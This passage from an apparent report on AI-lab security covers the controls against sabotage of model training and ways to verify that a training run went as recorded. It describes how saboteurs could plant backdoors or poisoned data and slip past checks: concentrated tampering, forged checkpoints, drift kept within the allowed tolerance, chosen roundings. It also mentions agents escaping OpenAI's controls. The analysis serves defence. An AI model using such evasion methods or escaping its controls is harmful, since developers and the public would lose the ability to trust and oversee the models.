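| Level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | No | Yes |
| NSA and partners | No | Yes, for data |
| Australian Signals Directorate | No | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, by name |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Not by name, but general cybersecurity should include it |
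| California's law on frontier AI | Yes | Yes, for weights, through required disclosure |

The binding rules are therefore the least specific about method. A company could comply with the California law by accurately describing weak controls. The technical documents are more detailed, but a developer can ignore them unless a regulator or customer requires their use.

### What developers disclose and what anyone has measured

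Developers usually describe which controls they have but not how well they perform. In May 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outbound traffic. Its February 2026 policy adds published risk reports and security plans. Outsiders can learn from these accounts what a company intends to do, but not whether an engineer could change a dataset unnoticed.

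The most informative disclosures of 2026 came after failures. OpenAI's account of its escaped agents and LiteLLM's account of its relaxed approval rule show how existing controls can fail, but not how many attacks those controls had stopped before.

There is some measured evidence about individual controls. Hawkins's attacks show that the permissions attached to a stolen credential determine whether an attacker can change a model. The audit of safetensors supports the claim that the format prevents files from running code, and the attacks of 2025 show what it costs to defeat confidential computing with physical access to the machine. None of this measures how much a complete set of controls reduces sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and that security firms try to poison frontier models, which would help fill this gap. RAND's level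 4 requires repeated attempts to steal the company's own weights, and a developer could make similar attempts to insert an unauthorised change.

The case for the security levels therefore rests mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed closely about levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and whether limits on output were useful or practical. They agreed strongly on the value of good basic security and of confidential computing, though RAND considered confidential computing not yet ready for production.

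More recent work also supports confidential computing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked it fourth in importance among possible improvements. This confirmation is not fully independent, because two of RAND's authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, co-wrote the paper, and the security specialist Phil Venables contributed to both works and to the level 5 draft. Gekker and colleagues also disclose that several of them work for companies that could profit from their recommendations. RAND had outside reviewers examine the paper with these conflicts in mind, which may have reduced any bias but is not a substitute for testing the controls.

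### Research speed and senior staff

Strong controls slow research. If 50 engineers each make four changes a day and a colleague spends ten minutes checking each one, the checks take 33 hours a day, which is full-time work for about four people. Banerjee and Aarne consider such slowdowns a major reason why companies do not adopt protections they know about. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to harm productivity and collaboration.

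The level 5 draft tries to limit the burden by dividing the work. Machines with direct access to the weights run only tested and signed code, and researchers cannot write and run code on them interactively. Experiments run on other machines, where people and AI systems can run code without a full review. This seems a sensible compromise, but it leaves the experiments less protected. An attacker who altered the results of small trials could lead a team to choose harmful settings for the main run, and the team would then approve and sign those settings itself. The Apertus team made a similar mistake without an attacker when it chose the learning rate for its discarded run.

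The draft's limits on outbound traffic may be too restrictive to accept, because they would block training that relies on data centres in different cities constantly exchanging gradients. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that, for some kinds of training, encrypted drives could be carried between sites once a day. They acknowledge that training across several sites might still be infeasible under these limits.

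Adding more controls may not reduce the risk from senior staff who can switch them off. RAND requires four independent layers of defence at level 4. If each layer failed 10% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker would get past all four 0.01% of the time. But if there is a 1% chance that someone with the authority to switch off all four is dishonest, under threat or impersonated, the overall risk is about 1%, and doubling the number of layers hardly changes it.

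At level 4, RAND also lets the security team refuse compromises and requires vetting of investors and other influential people. At level 5, it rules out any alternative way to recover a lost key, which would also keep executives from having a hidden means of access. The level 5 draft does less to restrain executives, because it has the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the site, and that person would normally report to the executives whose access the controls should limit. In the kind of government facility the draft imitates, an official outside the project certifies the site. Giving one part of a divided signing key to someone outside the company would prevent an executive from signing a model alone, but not from ordering staff to train the model differently.

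## Verifying that training ran as recorded

A signed provenance record lists the data, code and settings that supposedly produced a model's weights, but an engineer could train on extra data and leave it out of the record. To confirm that the listed inputs produced the weights, a second party has to repeat some of the training or obtain a mathematical proof that it ran as recorded.

Repeating the whole run costs about as much as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this for every model would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

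### Re-running segments

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a cheaper check:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples.
2. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like honest random numbers. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a verified record too.
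3. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches until the next one, and measures the distance between the result and the checkpoint the developer saved.
4. The segment passes if the distance is below a set tolerance.

Apertus 1.5 was trained starting from the finished weights of Apertus 1.0, so a record of the later training alone would not reveal tampering with the earlier model.

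Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 50 of them at random, using about 5% of the original training compute. If a saboteur altered one segment, the verifier has a 5% chance of catching it. If the saboteur altered 20, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the verifier catches at least one about 64% of the time. To raise this to 95%, the verifier would have to re-run about 140 segments, or 950 if only one segment was altered.

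A saboteur therefore has good reason to concentrate the tampering. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used could all fit into one segment of 1,000 steps, even with each document in a separate batch. Editing the weights at the end of training affects only the last segment, so the verifier should always re-run that segment and compare the released file with the final checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues re-run the training segments that produced the largest weight changes in each epoch, because a forged record is likely to contain unusually large jumps. This saves computation, but a forger who knows the rule can try to keep the forged changes small. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) notes that any such shortcut gives up some accuracy in exchange for less computation. Under *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first publishes a hash that fixes an epoch's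 checkpoints. The verifier picks segments using a random number generated after the hash is published, so the developer cannot prepare only the segments that the verifier will check.

### Forged training records

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model. They argued that a thief with the final weights would need at least as much computation to forge a record as to train the model honestly. Later the same year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged valid records with much less computation. The forger invents intermediate checkpoints, then adjusts training examples until a training step on them leads from one checkpoint to the next.

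Such forgeries are possible because different data can produce the same change in the weights. In the toy spam filter, a batch of ten messages containing "prize", eight of them spam, moves the weight from 0 to 0.03. A batch of five such messages, four of them spam, moves it by the same amount. A saboteur could hide poison by training on one set of examples and recording another. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing recorded examples with others while keeping the weight changes almost identical.

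*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) distinguishes forgeries by the order in which the attacker works. An attacker can fabricate the data or training algorithm and then run the training, or fabricate the checkpoints and then look for data that would account for them. Zhang and colleagues used the second approach.

Making forgery expensive is a weak defence against sabotage, because a state or a determined insider may pay more for a forgery than training costs. Choi and colleagues therefore aim to detect any forgery that is computationally feasible. Their main defence against invented data is to calculate the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different order, so a forger cannot design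 examples to fit particular checkpoints. The same rule restricts the tampering with random numbers described in the 2022 proof on undetectable backdoors.

They also test whether a checkpoint comes from training on the recorded data. A model temporarily fits recent examples better than unfamiliar ones, which they measure as

memorisation of an example = average loss on held-out data − loss on that example.

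In experiments with GPT-2 (124 million weights) and three Pythia models (up to 1 billion), memorisation of a segment's data was typically highest at the checkpoint saved right after training on that segment. Forged checkpoints made by averaging two real ones did not show this pattern. Tests on 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting any segments the verifier re-runs.

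The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. Re-running the affected segment of training did detect undeclared data when Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code, about 25 million tokens, to a segment of web text. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues would make up less than 0.1% of the same segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods miss small additions of data, including those that plant backdoors, and small edits to the weights. Their protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the data does not exist before training starts.

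### Why identical runs give different weights

A verifier cannot simply demand an exact match, because computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

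Short segments of a training run are much easier to check than the whole run, because small numerical differences grow during training. These differences arise because a graphics processor divides a sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of processor divide it differently. Jia and colleagues measured the error from repeating training as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. On CIFAR-10, the error was 0.001 for a single step but 0.955 for the whole run, even with the same starting weights and batches. Settings that force the software to use repeatable operations reduced the whole-run error only to 0.569.

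The verifier has to set the tolerance above this ordinary noise, so deliberate changes within the tolerance also pass. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints may fall within the same tolerance. In the toy filter, suppose the tolerance allows the rare word's weight to be off by 0.02 in each segment. A saboteur who lowers the weight by that amount in all 1,000 segments brings it to −20 without failing a check.

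*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds the result of each layer. Two processors then usually agree, but if a result lies very close to a rounding boundary, one may round up and the other down. The trainer records which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the auditor follows that record when repeating the run. If both have trained honestly, their weights match exactly, so they need only compare hashes of the weights. Training on even one undeclared document would normally change the hash.

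To find where two runs diverge, the trainer and auditor each arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which each higher hash is calculated from those below it. If the top hashes differ, they follow the mismatch down to the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to decide who is at fault.

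The method gave exact matches across three types of NVIDIA processor for an image model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding records took up 18–20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 91–96 for the image model, or roughly 7 terabytes over the image model's full run. The overhead could be much larger for current language models, because AI chips are fastest at low-precision arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work.

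A dishonest trainer could still choose among the permitted roundings. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor. As evidence, they show that rounding differences change a model less than reordering its data does, but this comparison measures ordinary variation rather than the most harmful choice an attacker could make. They acknowledge that the risk needs more study.

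### Proofs that reveal neither data nor weights

The auditor in these schemes has to see the developer's data and weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps both secret. The developer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the data and the model without revealing them. The developer then provides a zero-knowledge proof that correct training on that data produced that model. For the toy filter, the developer could prove that it updated the weights by the agreed rule on the committed messages, without revealing any message or weight.

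To make the proof, software turns each training step into equations over whole numbers and combines these into polynomials. The verifier then requests their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail when the verifier chooses from billions of points. For functions that are hard to express as equations, such as exponentials, the software uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but making it is slow because the proof must account for every intermediate number in the calculation.

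The largest language models in published proofs of training steps have 13 billion weights, but the proofs cover only the fine-tuning of small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *zkLoRA*). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), reports that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one processor, compared with about 40 minutes for the training. Taotao Wang is an author of both papers, so the review is not an independent check of the method.

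*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs for the same kind of fine-tuning, and *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each training step of a small, simple network in less than a second. These times are hard to compare because the models, hardware and security settings differ.

| Work | Training proved | Model size (weights) | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | All weights | 10 million | Under 1 second |
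| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All weights | 10 million | About 15 or 22 minutes; later papers differ |
| Liao and colleagues | Small added matrices | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small added matrices | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds |

A proof of fine-tuning does not show how the original model was trained, so a backdoor already in its weights could remain. Proving the pre-training of a large language model is not yet feasible. If the factor of 1,000 applied to pre-training, a one-month run would take about 83 years to prove on the same number of machines. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on proofs of training as at the prototype stage.

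An alternative that requires less computation is to prove a property of the finished model. With *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Despite the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title, the proof does not show which data or code produced the weights. The proved score, like other benchmark scores, can also fail to reveal a backdoor.

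### What a verified record can miss

| Tampering | Can verification reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Swapping the trained weights for others | Yes, if the verifier compares the released file with the verified one |
| Adding undeclared data | Yes, if the check covers that part of the run, though small amounts may fall within a tolerance |
| Altering the code or runtime during training | Yes, if the check covers that part and the verifier's own software is clean |
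| Poisoning data that the developer then declares | No |
| Hiding a backdoor in code or an architecture that the developer approves | No |
| Altering the model after verification, for example with a malicious compiler | No |

Verification can confirm that the developer followed the recorded recipe even if the recipe is harmful. Anyone who repeated training with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious loss code would get the same backdoor and report a match. But a verified record can help a defender who later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, because the record shows which models were trained on it.

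Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated training on the same type of processor, which makes small changes easier to detect. But if the verifier installs the same malicious runtime extension, the second run may reproduce the sabotage. Rahaman and colleagues suggest using separate software, which would avoid this.

No large developer is publicly known to have used these methods to let outsiders verify a full training run. One obstacle is that re-running a segment exposes confidential data and weights. The verifier may also need similar hardware. Open projects are easier to check. Choi and colleagues could test the Pythia models because Pythia's developers had published the checkpoints and the exact order of the data.

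A company could re-run segments of training internally without revealing anything to outsiders. A separate team could do this with a clean copy of the approved code, and look most closely at the last segments and any unusual jumps in the weights. This would be most useful against an insider who changes a run without approval, because the team could compare the result with what the company had agreed to train.
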